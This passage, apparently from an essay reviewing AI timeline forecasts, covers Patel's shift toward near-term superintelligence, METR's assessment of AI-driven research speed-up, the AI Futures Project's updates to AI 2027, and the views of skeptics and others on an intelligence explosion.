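Patel's change of mind is especially relevant because he had prominently argued that data holds AI back. Five months after his June essay on how much data models need, he wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

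He gives three main reasons. First, AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, and he thinks AI research is checkable enough for AI to make similar progress there. Second, he argues that AI research needs little new theory. Third, he sees signs that the acceleration has begun. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic and the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most, whose spending on them rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic says Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

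The spending and the share of work show how much the companies rely on AI, but Naam's comparison of tokens with experiments suggests that use can grow much faster than results. METR's assessment is better evidence because it measures how fast the models improved.

Patel still says that data is a big part of AI progress, but he tells critics that the gains came mainly from filtering and synthetic text, which need no outside experts. If so, automated researchers could produce these gains too. His answer is reasonable for pre-training but less convincing for skills such as negotiation, where nobody has yet collected the experience a model would need.

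The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved just as sharply. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone was AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier. At that point Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029.

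After METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They calculated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would have been without AI's help. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

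The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described an intelligence explosion during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. By November the group thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This large shift came mostly from one report about one company, which shows how uncertain these dates are. Several of the group's methods also simply extend recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI does. A data shortage that hasn't yet slowed progress wouldn't affect those results.

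Others have moved less or not at all. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. In September, Schulman guessed that in three to four years AI would surpass top experts at all work done on a computer. Naam thinks the loop in which AI improves AI is far too weak to sustain itself, so he expects no runaway improvement soon.

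In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Smith suspects that the debate over an explosion is the wrong way to think about AI safety. The case of the cheap copies supports his view, because the danger in that case grows without an explosion.

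Recent track records favour the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and only slightly so. But 18 months is a short test, and developers could still find plenty of checkable tasks to train on during that time.

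The remaining disagreement is smaller than it sounds. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the argument that a lack of experts' knowledge now holds AI back. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. They agree that either figure is high enough that the world needs a plan.
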